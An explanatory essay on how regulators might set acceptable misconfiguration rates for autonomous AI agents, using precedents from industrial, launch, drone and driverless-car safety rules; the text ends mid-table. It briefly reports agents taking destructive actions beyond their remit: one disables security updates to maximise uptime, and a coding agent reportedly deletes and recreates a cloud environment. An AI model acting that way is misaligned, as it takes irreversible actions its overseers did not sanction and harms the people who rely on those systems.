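# Setting acceptable misconfiguration rates for autonomous agents that can harm third parties

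## What a misconfiguration rate measures and who bears the risk

An autonomous agent is software that chooses and carries out actions over many steps without a person approving each one. Before it starts, people write its instructions, give it accounts and permissions, and connect it to other systems. The agent is misconfigured if any of these settings differs from what the responsible people intended or should have intended. The misconfiguration rate is the share of units that are misconfigured, where a unit may be a deployment, a run, an hour of operation or a change to the settings. Regulators and deployers (the organisations that put agents to work) need to decide how high that rate may go, because a misconfigured agent can harm people who never chose to use it.

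Most current agents use a large language model to decide what to do next, but the model alone does not determine how they fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 documented incidents and concluded that the same model on the same task can fail differently under different configurations. When people deploy an agent, they set how much it does between human checks.

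The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *configuration settings* as the changeable parameters that affect a computer system's function or security. For an agent, these include its goal, the events that trigger it, the tools it can use and the data it can reach. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from four allied countries, gives an example of a bad setting in which a calendar bot can access everybody's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. Suppose the office manager at a medical clinic wants such a bot to rearrange one doctor's appointments but, on the set-up page, gives it permission to change every doctor's calendar. The bot is misconfigured even though its software works as designed.

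The words "or should have intended" matter because people often choose bad settings on purpose. The office manager may have picked the wider permission to avoid filling in the form again for the next doctor. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a standard reference from 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, classes such choices as deliberate faults without malice and notes that people often recognise them as faults only after the system has misbehaved. So somebody has to write down the right setting beforehand, or the count will include only the mistakes that led to trouble. One definition in NIST's *misconfiguration* entry works this way, including any setting that violates a configuration policy.

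The policy itself may be poor. *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) points out that a setting is an "error" only because it does not match the developers' requirements. In one of the paper's cases, the directory server OpenLDAP crashed if a user asked for more than 16 "listener threads", a limit that the manual did not mention. The developer refused to change the code or the manual, arguing that the setting was invalid. Each such crash would count towards the users' misconfiguration rate, although the developers were better placed to prevent it.

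### Hardware faults, software defects and harmful behaviour

A worn-out disk fails at a random moment. Bell, of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, contrasts such failures with systematic ones, which come from mistakes in specification, design or data entry and recur whenever the same conditions arise. Duplication works well against random failures. If each of two independent devices fails once in a thousand demands, both will fail together about once in a million. Misconfigurations are systematic failures, so spare equipment does not protect against them. A second calendar bot with the same wrong permission can do exactly what the first one can.

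The line between a misconfiguration and a software defect is harder to draw. In *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reviewed 168,054 problems reported by users of programs such as MySQL and Nginx. They kept only the 772 cases in which a change of settings had solved the problem. By this test the clinic has a misconfiguration, since narrowing the permission fixes the problem without a code change. The test is less decisive for agents than for databases, because an operator can often work around an agent's defect by adding a sentence to its instructions. The test would then wrongly classify the defect as a misconfiguration.

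Agents can also cause harm when they are configured correctly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat this as a separate class of risk, and give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. One event can involve both kinds of risk. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" for a brief disruption of one of its cloud services in December 2025, while an anonymous source in a Financial Times report, relayed by TechTarget, said that a coding agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Both accounts can be true, because a permission can make a deletion possible and an agent can then choose to carry it out. A misconfiguration rate counts only the wrong permission. The probability that a misconfigured agent takes a harmful action is a separate quantity, the conditional harm rate.

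### Choosing the unit

Suppose a company runs a calendar bot for 20 clinics during a 30-day month. Each clinic has its own deployment, an installed copy with its own settings. The copies are always on, for a total of 14,400 hours. Together they complete 10,000 runs, where a run is one task from start to finish. Staff make 400 changes to the settings, and two of them are wrong. One lets the bot at a quiet clinic alter every doctor's calendar for the whole month, though it completes only 10 runs in that time. The other is made at a different clinic, where somebody connects the bot to the live appointment book instead of the test copy, and a colleague corrects this after one hour and one run.

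| Unit | Misconfigured | All | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment (wrong at any time in the month) | 2 | 20 | 10% |
| Hour of operation | 721 | 14,400 | 5% |
| Change to the settings | 2 | 400 | 0.5% |
| Run | 11 | 10,000 | 0.11% |

The highest figure is about ninety times the lowest, and all four are correct. If the wide permission had been at the busiest clinic, which had 2,000 runs that month, the rate per run would have been 20% and the other three rates would not have changed. A company can make itself look careful by choosing its unit after seeing the results, which is a good reason for a regulator to name the unit first.

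The best unit for a misconfiguration rate depends on how the harm occurs. Measuring over runs makes sense if each task can hurt somebody, as when a bot moves an appointment. Measuring over hours is better for access that an intruder could exploit at any moment. A rate per change measures the quality of the deployer's set-up work, but not how long a mistake stays in place.

Collections of incidents cannot supply a rate in any of these units, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. Wang and colleagues coded 453 of their incidents as low autonomy and 242 as high, but they warn that such counts describe what people reported, not how common the failures are. The count of failures is also incomplete. They sampled 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that proportion, the search missed about 230 cases.

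### Why the deployer's own choice allows too many errors

A third party is a person or organisation that neither runs the agent nor agreed to its risks, such as a patient whose appointment disappears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the effects of one purchase order placed by an agent to the vendor's books, a rival's revenue, the manufacturer's cash and, where the goods are safety-critical, the risk to workers. None of these parties had a say in giving the agent its authority. Some of these effects are ordinary commerce, and a rival who loses a sale to a correct order has no complaint, but those harmed by a mistaken order may have one. Economists call a harm that falls on people outside the arrangement an externality.

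An invented calculation gives the effect on error rates. Let *p* be the probability that a deployment has a misconfiguration. Checking costs 1/*p* dollars per deployment, in staff time and in delay, so halving the error rate doubles the bill. Each misconfigured deployment costs the deployer $10,000 on average and costs outsiders $30,000. A deployer that counts only its own money wants to make

1/*p* + 10,000*p*

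as small as possible. The minimum lies at *p* = √(1/10,000), which is 1%. With the outsiders' losses included, the sum becomes

1/*p* + 40,000*p*

and its minimum lies at *p* = √(1/40,000), or 0.5%. Going from 1% to 0.5% would raise the deployer's total cost from $200 to $250 per deployment and cut the outsiders' expected loss from $300 to $150. Everyone together would be $100 better off, but the deployer would be $50 worse off and has no financial reason to do it. The factor of two comes from the invented numbers. The direction does not: as long as lower error rates cost more and outsiders carry some of the loss, the deployer will prefer more errors than the joint calculation allows.

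Economic models of AI deployment predict the same bias. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), competing firms choose how many agents to run and how much to spend on verifying their work. As the liability a firm actually faces approaches zero, its verification spending falls towards the feasible minimum. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a single firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to invest in security. When a breach would cause the firm large losses, a more capable system can even lead it to deploy less. But the firm responds only to the losses it counts, so if it ignores outsiders' losses, it will deploy more widely than if it had to bear them. Both papers are theoretical, and they support the direction of the bias but don't estimate its size.

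Liability is the textbook remedy. If the deployer had to pay the outsiders' $30,000 every time, it would choose a 0.5% rate without any regulator. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, lets injured people claim without a contract, but they must show who caused the harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, explains that this is difficult because many firms help build and deploy an agent, and the injured person may not know that an agent was involved. If only half the victims in the example recovered their losses, the deployer would choose a rate of about 0.63%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the general point that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

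Another problem with setting an error rate by total cost is that a large enough saving for the deployer could justify almost any loss to third parties, who never agreed to the trade. A regulator may therefore start with a harm limit, the highest frequency of a specified harm to third parties that it will accept, and derive the error rate from that.

### When several operators share a system

In a shared-risk setting, several operators use the same systems and one operator's failure can harm others. Suppose 30 haulage firms use agents to book lorry slots at the same port. One firm has set its agent to book again whenever a confirmation is slow, and on a busy morning the agent fills the port's timetable with duplicate bookings. The other firms' lorries wait at the gate, and shops inland run short of stock.

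If each of the 30 firms has a 1% chance of such an error in a given month, independently of the others, the chance that at least one firm has it that month is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Each firm could run for years without an incident while the port had one roughly every four months. So a limit for each operator has to account for the number of operators.

Assuming that misconfigurations are independent is also optimistic, because the firms may have copied their settings from one supplier's template. A mistake in the template would then reach all 30 agents at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. This makes bad months rarer but much worse, and a port that can absorb one faulty agent may be unable to cope with 30.

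### From a wrong setting to damage

A misconfiguration does no damage until some input activates it; Avižienis and colleagues call the fault dormant until then. The clinic's bot may hold its excessive permission for months without touching the wrong calendar. Then a doctor types "clear my Friday", and the bot deletes the Friday appointments of every doctor in the building. This deletion is the harmful action. Barriers may stand between it and the patients. These are separate safeguards that can stop a misconfiguration from becoming harm, such as a prompt that asks for confirmation of bulk deletions or a receptionist who notices the empty page. If they fail, a patient misses an operation. The clinic may also have a hard limit, an automatic cap on what the agent can do, such as twenty changes an hour. The cap would keep the loss small however often staff got the permissions wrong.

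*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a similar chain for investigators. Design and training choices predispose an agent to error. Conditions of use, such as access to more tools than the task needs, then help cause the error. The last link before the harm is the agent's own mistake in understanding or acting. An investigator who looked only at that mistake would record that the bot misread "my Friday" but would not examine the permission.

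Each link has its own probability, and multiplying these probabilities gives the frequency of damage. Two clinics with the same misconfiguration rate can therefore expose their patients to very different risks, for example if one clinic's bot asks before deleting and nobody at the other clinic reads the calendar until Friday morning. The multiplication must account for links that fail together. If the excessive permission also lets the bot switch off the confirmation prompt, one mistake both enables the harmful action and removes a safeguard against it.

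### Three ways of setting a limit

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", which leaves open what is acceptable. Three traditions have answers:

- A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for judging whether a risk is acceptable, for example a numerical ceiling or the requirement in English law to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable".
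- Safety integrity levels (SILs) are four bands of required reliability for a safety function, such as an emergency shut-off, in IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems.
- An error budget, a tool of teams that run large online services, is the number of failures allowed in a period, with agreed consequences when the service has used it up.

The traditions overlap in places. According to Ladkin (2008), Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to assess whether a safety-critical system meets the "reasonably practicable" requirement.

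A limit can also be too strict. Avižienis and colleagues count an unjustifiably high requirement as a fault because it raises costs and can cause a project to fail. Their example is a planned American air traffic control system, which was initially limited to three seconds of complete outage a year. The new contract in 1994 raised the limit to five minutes.

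## How much harm to bystanders regulators accept

Regulators of factories, rockets, drones and driverless cars have already set limits on how often an activity may kill people who never agreed to the risk. Most of these limits are expressed in deaths, so they do not fit an agent that deletes appointments or floods a port with bookings. The methods used to set them are more useful, though each has a known weakness.

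The fullest public account of these methods is *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued in 2001. HSE sorts regulators' rules into three kinds. An equity-based rule gives everybody a right to a certain level of protection, whatever others stand to gain. A utility-based rule compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. A technology-based rule requires the best controls available, and HSE points out that such a rule would require furniture workshops to be as clean as medicine factories. HSE's own framework combines all three. Risks above a ceiling are unacceptable, risks below a much lower line are "broadly acceptable", and risks in between are tolerable if the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable.

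### A ceiling for each person

A regulator that uses a fixed individual limit sets the highest yearly probability of death that any one person may face. An analyst then estimates the risk to the people most exposed. If the estimate is above the limit and no further precaution can bring it below, the regulator forbids the activity, however useful it is. HSE sets the limit at 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable.

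*Third Party Risk Indicators and Their Use in Safety Regulations* (Jiang, Blom and Sharpanskykh, 2020) gives the Dutch ceiling for populated areas around airports, transport routes and hazardous installations as 1 in a million a year. That is a hundredth of the British ceiling for the public, and the same level at which HSE usually stops asking for further reductions. The practical difference is probably smaller, because British operators must keep reducing a risk after they have met the ceiling.

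Railway engineers derive such a ceiling under the European standard EN 50126 with a method they call minimum endogenous mortality. A new technical system should not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group that dies least often, children between 5 and 15, which the standard puts at 2 in 10,000 a year. The engineers assume that a person lives among about twenty technical systems and allow each a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The assumed number of systems is the method's weak point, because a person may soon deal with hundreds of agents, and a regulator would have to decide whether to count these as hundreds of systems or one.

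A limit can also be so high that it changes nothing. HSE concedes that its limits "rarely bite", because it derived them for the activities that are hardest to control. In 1999/2000 the death rate among British workers in farming, forestry and related trades was 1 in 12,984, about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. If a regulator of autonomous agents copied the worst tolerable figure from a dangerous industry, it would let most deployers get worse. HSE also notes that individual limits often lead analysts to assume the worst case at every step, so that they overestimate the risk and demand precautions that cost far more than they are worth.

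Averages can also hide risks concentrated in one group. In the late 1990s the yearly risk of death from gas in Britain was 1 in 1,510,000 across the whole population, which is inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE still stepped up enforcement, because the deaths were concentrated among tenants, often young people, whose landlords had skipped cheap safety checks on their heaters. An average over everybody would likewise hide the risk from a deployer who saves an hour by not checking an agent's permissions.

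American rules for rocket launches limit both the risk to each person and the total risk to the public, because a limit for each person does not limit the total. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR), allows each member of the public at most a 1 in a million chance of death or serious injury per launch. It also limits the expected number of these casualties among the whole public to 0.0001 per launch, or one per 10,000 launches.

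Suppose a rocket's path crosses a region where a million people each have a one in a billion chance of being injured by debris. Each person's risk is far below the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties is 0.001, ten times the collective limit, so the operator may not launch. Now suppose that the only person at risk is a farmer near the pad, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury. The launch would meet the collective limit but still be forbidden because the farmer's risk exceeds the individual limit.

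### Weighing the cost of a precaution

Below the ceiling, British law requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner killed by a collapse in a coal mine. The employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

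To do this with numbers, an analyst needs a price for preventing a death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001. This figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE stresses that the figure is not the value society or a court would put on a real person's life.

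A hypothetical drone company could fit its aircraft with parachutes for £300,000 a year. They would prevent one death every ten years, which HSE would value at £100,000 a year. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the parachutes because they cost three times the benefit. Under the British test, the answer depends on how large a disproportion counts as "gross". In its evidence to the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of two where the risk to the public is low and ten where it is high. The company could refuse the parachutes at a factor of two but would have to buy them at ten.

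No formula sets the factor between those values, and the company estimates its own costs. HSE says that most precautions against everyday hazards come from established good practice, without explicit calculation. This works for scaffolding, where inspectors know what a careful firm does, but less well for a technology that firms have only recently begun to use. When an activity has no established good practice, HSE will look for it in comparable activities.

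The British test is also difficult to use for setting a misconfiguration rate, because it determines when an operator can stop adding precautions, and the error rate is whatever remains at that point. The test can push a rate below an existing limit but cannot supply the limit.

Cost-benefit analysis without the gross disproportion test produces a rate, like the 0.5% calculated earlier for a deployer and outsiders together, but it sets no upper limit on risk. HSE objects to using it alone because some risks are too high or too terrible for society to accept, whatever the benefit.

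### "At least as good as what exists"

A regulator can avoid naming an absolute limit by picking an existing system, measuring how much harm it does, and requiring the new system to be no worse. French railway engineers call this *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". "Overall" means that the new system may be worse in one respect if it is better in others.

European drone rules follow this principle. The *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, contains a risk assessment method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA chose its safety targets so that drones would endanger outsiders no more than manned aircraft do. The target on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, it is fewer than one collision per 10 million flight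 hours where it is mainly pilots who keep aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers do.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of driverless cars to show that the automated driving system will not increase the overall risk to occupants and other road users compared with manually driven vehicles. A footnote gives an "indicative" criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours. This figure is not binding, and a manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

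The regulation also requires the comparison for each safety-relevant scenario. Suppose a driverless car causes far fewer motorway crashes than human drivers but hits slightly more pedestrians at crossings. It might easily pass the overall comparison because its passengers are so much safer, but it would fail the one for crossings. This protects bystanders from being put at greater risk to make passengers safer. A regulator of agents could similarly require separate comparisons for the deployer's customers and for outsiders.

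How strict the rule is depends on which drivers the car is compared with. The JRC, the European Commission's in-house science service, explains that the 10⁻⁷ figure comes from aggregate data on EU road accidents, including those involving drunk and distracted drivers. A car that matches this average could therefore still be more dangerous than a sober driver. Under the regulation, manufacturers must take account of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles where data exist, and the JRC acknowledges that its example does not do this.

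Later rules have not replaced the number. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation for cars that park themselves but left the footnote unchanged. It added a requirement that a self-parking car, which may go no faster than 30 km/h, avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path. A car can nearly always stop at that speed, so the Commission could require this without allowing a failure rate.

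In June 2026 a UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley had noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft prescribed no single performance figure. The draft's benchmark was a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a better reference than the average driver, but it is harder to measure because accident records do not sort drivers by how careful they were.

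An "at least as good" standard can fail for agents in a way it mostly doesn't for driving, because an agent may do far more work than a person would. A clinic's receptionist may move 50 appointments a day, while a bot can move thousands. If the bot makes mistakes at the same rate per appointment, it passes a per-task comparison but can still cause many times the harm. The comparison protects outsiders only if it covers total harm, or if the amount of work stays the same.

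### Accidents that harm many people at once

A ceiling on individual risk doesn't distinguish a hundred separate deaths from one disaster that kills a hundred people. Many regulators make that distinction with a frequency-number curve, or FN curve. The horizontal axis is a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis is *F*, how often per year the activity causes an accident that kills *N* or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the activity's curve must stay below it everywhere.

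Jiang and colleagues write the usual limit line as

*F* < *C* / *N*ᵅ

where *C* sets the height of the line and α its steepness. They report that Britain uses α = 1, which they call risk neutral, and the Netherlands α = 2, which they call risk averse. HSE gives one point for Britain: an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A line with α = 1 through that point has *C* = 0.01.

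One invented chemical plant kills a single neighbour once a century on average. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 100 neighbours, and otherwise kills nobody. Both cause one expected death per century, and both lie exactly on the line with α = 1. If the regulator keeps the same limit for single deaths but uses α = 2, the explosion must become a hundred times rarer, at 1 in a million a year.

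The argument against the steeper line is that it values a person who dies alone less than one who dies in a crowd. But large accidents also do damage beyond the deaths themselves, as when they overwhelm hospitals. This is a strong argument for the steeper line when agents share a system such as the port's, where the harm can grow faster than the number of failures.

HSE based its criterion on an examination of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a stadium, so it is not evidence of what the public would accept from software.

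HSE counts everything that one company controls at one location as a "single activity", so that a company cannot divide its plant on paper and claim a full allowance for each part. Location means little for agents. If the haulage firms all use one supplier's template, it makes sense to count everything that runs on that template as a single activity.

American launch rules also allow operators to address the risk of disaster by limiting the damage that follows a failure. An operator can meet the rule on high-consequence events by showing that any reasonably foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties. Alternatively, it can have a system that aborts the flight, or demonstrate sufficient reliability to the regulator. An operator that takes the first route does not need to prove how rarely its rocket fails to meet this rule. A hard limit on what an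 agent can do could similarly reduce the need to prove how rarely the agent is misconfigured.

### The figures side by side

| Rule | Harm | Limit | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ceiling, workers | Death of one person | 1 in 1,000 | Person-year | HSE |
| British ceiling, public | Death of one person | 1 in 10,000 | Person-year | HSE |
| British "broadly acceptable" line | Death of one person | 1 in 1,000,000 | Person-year | HSE |
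| Dutch ceiling, public | Death of one person | 1 in 1,000,000 | Person-year | Jiang and colleagues |
| Minimum endogenous mortality | Death of one person | 1 in 100,000 | Person-year | EN 50126 |
| British major industrial site | Accident with 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 | Site-year | HSE |
| US launch, individual | Death or serious injury of one person | 1 in 1,000,000 | Launch | eCFR |
| US launch, whole public | Expected deaths and serious injuries | 0.0001 | Launch | eCFR |
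| EU drones, ground | Deaths of outsiders | 1 per 1,000,000 | Flight hour | EASA |
| EU drones, air (mainly uncontrolled) | Mid-air collisions | 1 per 10,000,000 | Flight hour | EASA |
| EU drones, air (mainly controlled) | Mid-air collisions | 1 per 1,000,000,000 | Flight hour | EASA |
| EU automated driving (indicative) | Deaths, including occupants | 1 per 10,000,000 | Hour of operation | EUR-Lex |

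The figure of one in a million appears in four rows, with three different meanings. A limit per person-year caps a particular person's risk from everything the activity does in a year. A limit per launch caps that person's risk from one launch and applies separately to the next. A limit per flight hour covers deaths wherever they occur, and the number it allows grows with the amount of flying, so it does not cap any particular person's risk.

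Converting one unit into another takes facts that the limits themselves do not contain. Suppose a drone company flies for 20,000 hours a year over a town of 50,000 people and just meets the target of one death per million hours. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 a year. For the average resident, the yearly risk is

(deaths per hour × hours per year) / residents = (0.000001 × 20,000) / 50,000

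or 1 in 2.5 million. This is below every individual ceiling in the table. Now let half the risk fall on 500 people who live under the company's favourite route. Their yearly risk is 1 in 50,000, which the British ceiling would allow and the Dutch ceiling would forbid. If nine more companies start similar services across the town, the average resident's risk rises to 1 in 250,000, and every company still meets its hourly target.

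The risks from launches add up in the same way. If each of *n* launches in a year has a probability *r* of injuring a person, their yearly risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very nearly *n* × *r* when the risk is small. At a spaceport with 100 launches a year, the nearest neighbour could face a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 even if no launch exceeded its limit of 1 in a million. That equals HSE's ceiling for the public, though the American rule also counts serious injuries.

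Jiang and colleagues compared European and American drone rules in 2020, and their main finding was that the rules ignored how risk accumulates over many flights. EASA's newer edition of the method still states its targets per flight hour. The omission would matter more for agents, because a company can start a thousand copies in an afternoon. A limit per hour or per task needs to be paired with a limit on total risk, or the public's risk will grow with the industry.

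### Imposing a risk without consent

HSE limits, American launch rules and drone rules all give the most protection to people who have the least to do with the activity. HSE allows workers ten times the risk it allows the public. American launch rules set an individual risk limit ten times higher for people who work at the launch site on other operations than for the general public. Drone rules have separate provisions for people who take part in the operation, and EASA says they should give informed consent to the risk.

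In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much consent affects the risks people accept. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with estimated benefits in dollars for activities such as skiing, hunting and electricity supply. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks about a thousand times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. The factor of ten in the official limits is much smaller, though employment is less voluntary than skiing.

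Starr inferred acceptance from what people put up with, which is a poor guide for involuntary risks. A family that cannot afford to move away from a chemical plant has not meaningfully accepted the risk, and a patient may not know that the clinic uses a bot. Starr's result supports a stricter limit for outsiders but does not show how strict it should be.

People's expectations also depend on who is responsible for whom. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. The historical death rate in such activities was low, and HSE usually reserved licensing for much greater hazards such as explosives. After public consultation, the government still required providers to be licensed. HSE explains that society expects very high standards from organisations that take charge of young people. By the same reasoning, a school's agent might need a stricter limit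 than a wine merchant's.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson requires more than a low probability of harm for a risk to be acceptable. He starts from the idea that everybody has a right not to be put at risk by others. Taken strictly, this would forbid driving, since every driver endangers strangers. Hansson's solution is to treat risk as an exchange. Other drivers may put me at some risk because I may do the same to them, and we are all better off for being able to drive. Exposing somebody to a risk is then acceptable only if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage, however much other people gain.

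The haulage firms at the port come close to such an exchange, since each puts the others at risk and each saves time with its own agent. A patient at the clinic may also gain if the bot finds her an earlier appointment. But suppose a debt collector's agent is connected to the wrong address book and sends demands to a woman who has never borrowed anything. She gets no benefit from the agent. On Hansson's view, making the error rarer would not be enough to justify exposing her to the risk. The debt collector or the regulator would have to give her a share of the benefit or change the arrangement.

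Defenders of aggregate welfare reply that such a requirement can make people worse off. If everybody's gains and losses count equally, a small risk to a few is worth taking when it prevents greater harm to many, and over a long series of such decisions most people will come out ahead. Refusing every project that leaves somebody uncompensated would block some that save lives. HSE's example of electricity appears to support them. Electricity kills about one person in a million in Britain each year, but it saves many more by heating homes and running life-support machines.

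The electricity example does not show which view is right, because nearly everyone at risk from electricity also uses it, so Hansson could accept that risk too. The disagreement is about cases where one group gains and another loses. Many economists would approve a project if the winners gained enough to compensate the losers and still be better off, even if the winners paid nothing. Hansson requires that the people at risk also benefit.

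The deployer of a misconfigured agent usually keeps the savings while outsiders bear part of the loss, so the hard case is the usual one. The aggregate argument is weakest here, since the deployer could often compensate the people it harms but chooses not to. Without settling the philosophical question, a regulator can cap the risk to each outsider, use cost-benefit analysis to push the risk lower, and require the deployer to pay for any remaining damage. HSE's framework already includes the first two measures. Compensation would partly meet Hansson's demand, but only for losses that money can repair.

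### When the harm is data, money or service

EASA's drone method counts only deaths because a death is well defined, hardly any go unreported, and the rate per flight hour is easy to calculate. Damage to critical infrastructure is more complicated, and countries differ in how seriously they take it, so EASA leaves it to a separate assessment with the organisations that run the infrastructure. National authorities may also consider privacy, cybersecurity, financial loss or disruption to a community. The method sets no target for these, although they are the main harms from a calendar bot or a purchasing agent.

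Converting all harms into money is the simplest substitute, but it gives strange results when applied mechanically to financial loss. HSE does something similar for injuries, which it values by comparing how society rates them against the risk of death. If a death is valued at £1 million, the British ceiling on the public's risk of death, 1 in 10,000 a year, works out at £100 per person per year. Few people would agree that a company may carelessly cost every outsider £100 a year because this is "equivalent" to a tolerable risk of death. HSE does not use its figures this way, and a regulator of agents should not either.

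Launch rules contain a better model for lost service, because they protect "critical assets" as well as people. A launch may have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any such asset lose its function, or 1 in 10,000 if the asset is a critical payload. Federal agencies identify the assets that they own or depend on. A port regulator could treat the lorry booking system the same way. It would limit the yearly probability that all 30 agents together cause a loss of function, for example two hours in which most hauliers cannot book. The people who depend on the service, rather than the agents' owners, would decide what counts as a loss.

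Lost or leaked data are harder to handle, because the damage may come years later and the victim may never trace it to the leak. Regulators of toxic chemicals have a similar problem with diseases that develop slowly. According to HSE, they limit the concentration of a substance in workplace air, using the dose as a stand-in for the risk. The number of records an agent exposes could serve as the dose. As with chemicals, the type matters as well as the amount, since leaking the addresses of ten people hiding from violent partners can do more harm than leaking ten thousand shop addresses. A limit would need to treat classes of data separately, or deployers would protect the largest files first.

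Financial losses are easy to count, but a total can mislead because it doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A loss of £1 million might mean £1 for each of a million customers or the failure of one small supplier. As with rocket launches, a regulator needs to limit the loss to any one outsider as well as the total. It can also use an FN curve with pounds or affected customers on the horizontal axis. The regulator may reasonably accept more frequent losses where the deployer's repayment is quick and certain than where victims must sue.

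Misconfigured agents can still cause deaths. The individual and collective measures that Jiang and colleagues define cover deaths from the "direct consequences" of an aircraft accident. An analyst who followed that definition would not count a patient who died a month after a clinic's bot canceled her operation. A regulator of agents has to say whether delayed and indirect deaths count and who investigates them.

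A harm limit for the clinics' calendar bots might then have two parts. No patient should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of missing an operation because of a bot's mistake. And the bots should cause 100 or more patients to lose their appointments on the same day no more than once in 50 years across all 20 clinics. These numbers are invented, and patients might reasonably want stricter ones. But each part specifies the harm, the people it protects, the period and the group of agents it covers, so the company cannot meet the limit by choosing a convenient unit afterwards.

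## How safety integrity levels turn tolerable harm into failure rates

A harm limit sets how often damage may happen, but the people who build a safeguard need to know how often it may fail. Engineers in process plants, which handle oil, gas and chemicals, convert one into the other with IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998, after plants had begun to replace electrical relays with programmable controllers. *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter (Lundteigen, 2026), lists the objections to the new controllers, both of which also apply to AI agents: software faults could stay hidden for long periods, and a program was easier to change than a wired circuit.

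### From a hazard to a failure rate

The standard separates dangerous equipment and its ordinary control system from the safety functions that protect people against them. A safety function is one particular protective action, such as closing the inlet of a tank when the pressure gets too high. To decide how reliable it must be, engineers:

1. identify a hazardous event and its causes;
2. estimate how often the event would happen without protection;
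3. compare this with the frequency that the harm limit allows;
4. assign the missing risk reduction to safety functions and other safeguards.

Lundteigen works through the case of a tank that separates gas from liquid. About once a year the outlet valve closes unexpectedly and pressure builds up. The plant can tolerate a dangerous overpressure once in 1,000 years, so its safeguards must make the event 1,000 times rarer. A mechanical relief valve that fails one time in ten supplies a factor of ten. The automatic shut-off of the inlet has to supply the remaining factor of 100, so it may fail at most once in 100 demands:

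1 per year × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000 per year

The multiplication is valid only if the relief valve and the shut-off fail independently.

A tank can overpressurise for several reasons, and the limit applies to all of them together. In a fuller version of the example, Lundteigen adds up the causes and gets one dangerous event in 833 years, against a stricter limit of one in 10,000 years. Adding a safety function that fails one time in 20 reduces the rate to about one in 16,700 years. A whole site's allowance must also cover many hazards. Norwegian offshore companies often accept the loss of a main safety feature, such as the escape routes, once in 10,000 years, and typically allow any single hazardous event only a tenth of that frequency.

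The second step is the hardest to carry over to agents because no handbook lists how often, for example, a calendar bot with too much access tries to delete every event in a calendar. Plant engineers can look up how often a valve fails in data handbooks, and even so Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, warns that the unprotected risk can be difficult to estimate.

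### The four levels

Of the standard's four safety integrity levels, SIL 4 is the strictest.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
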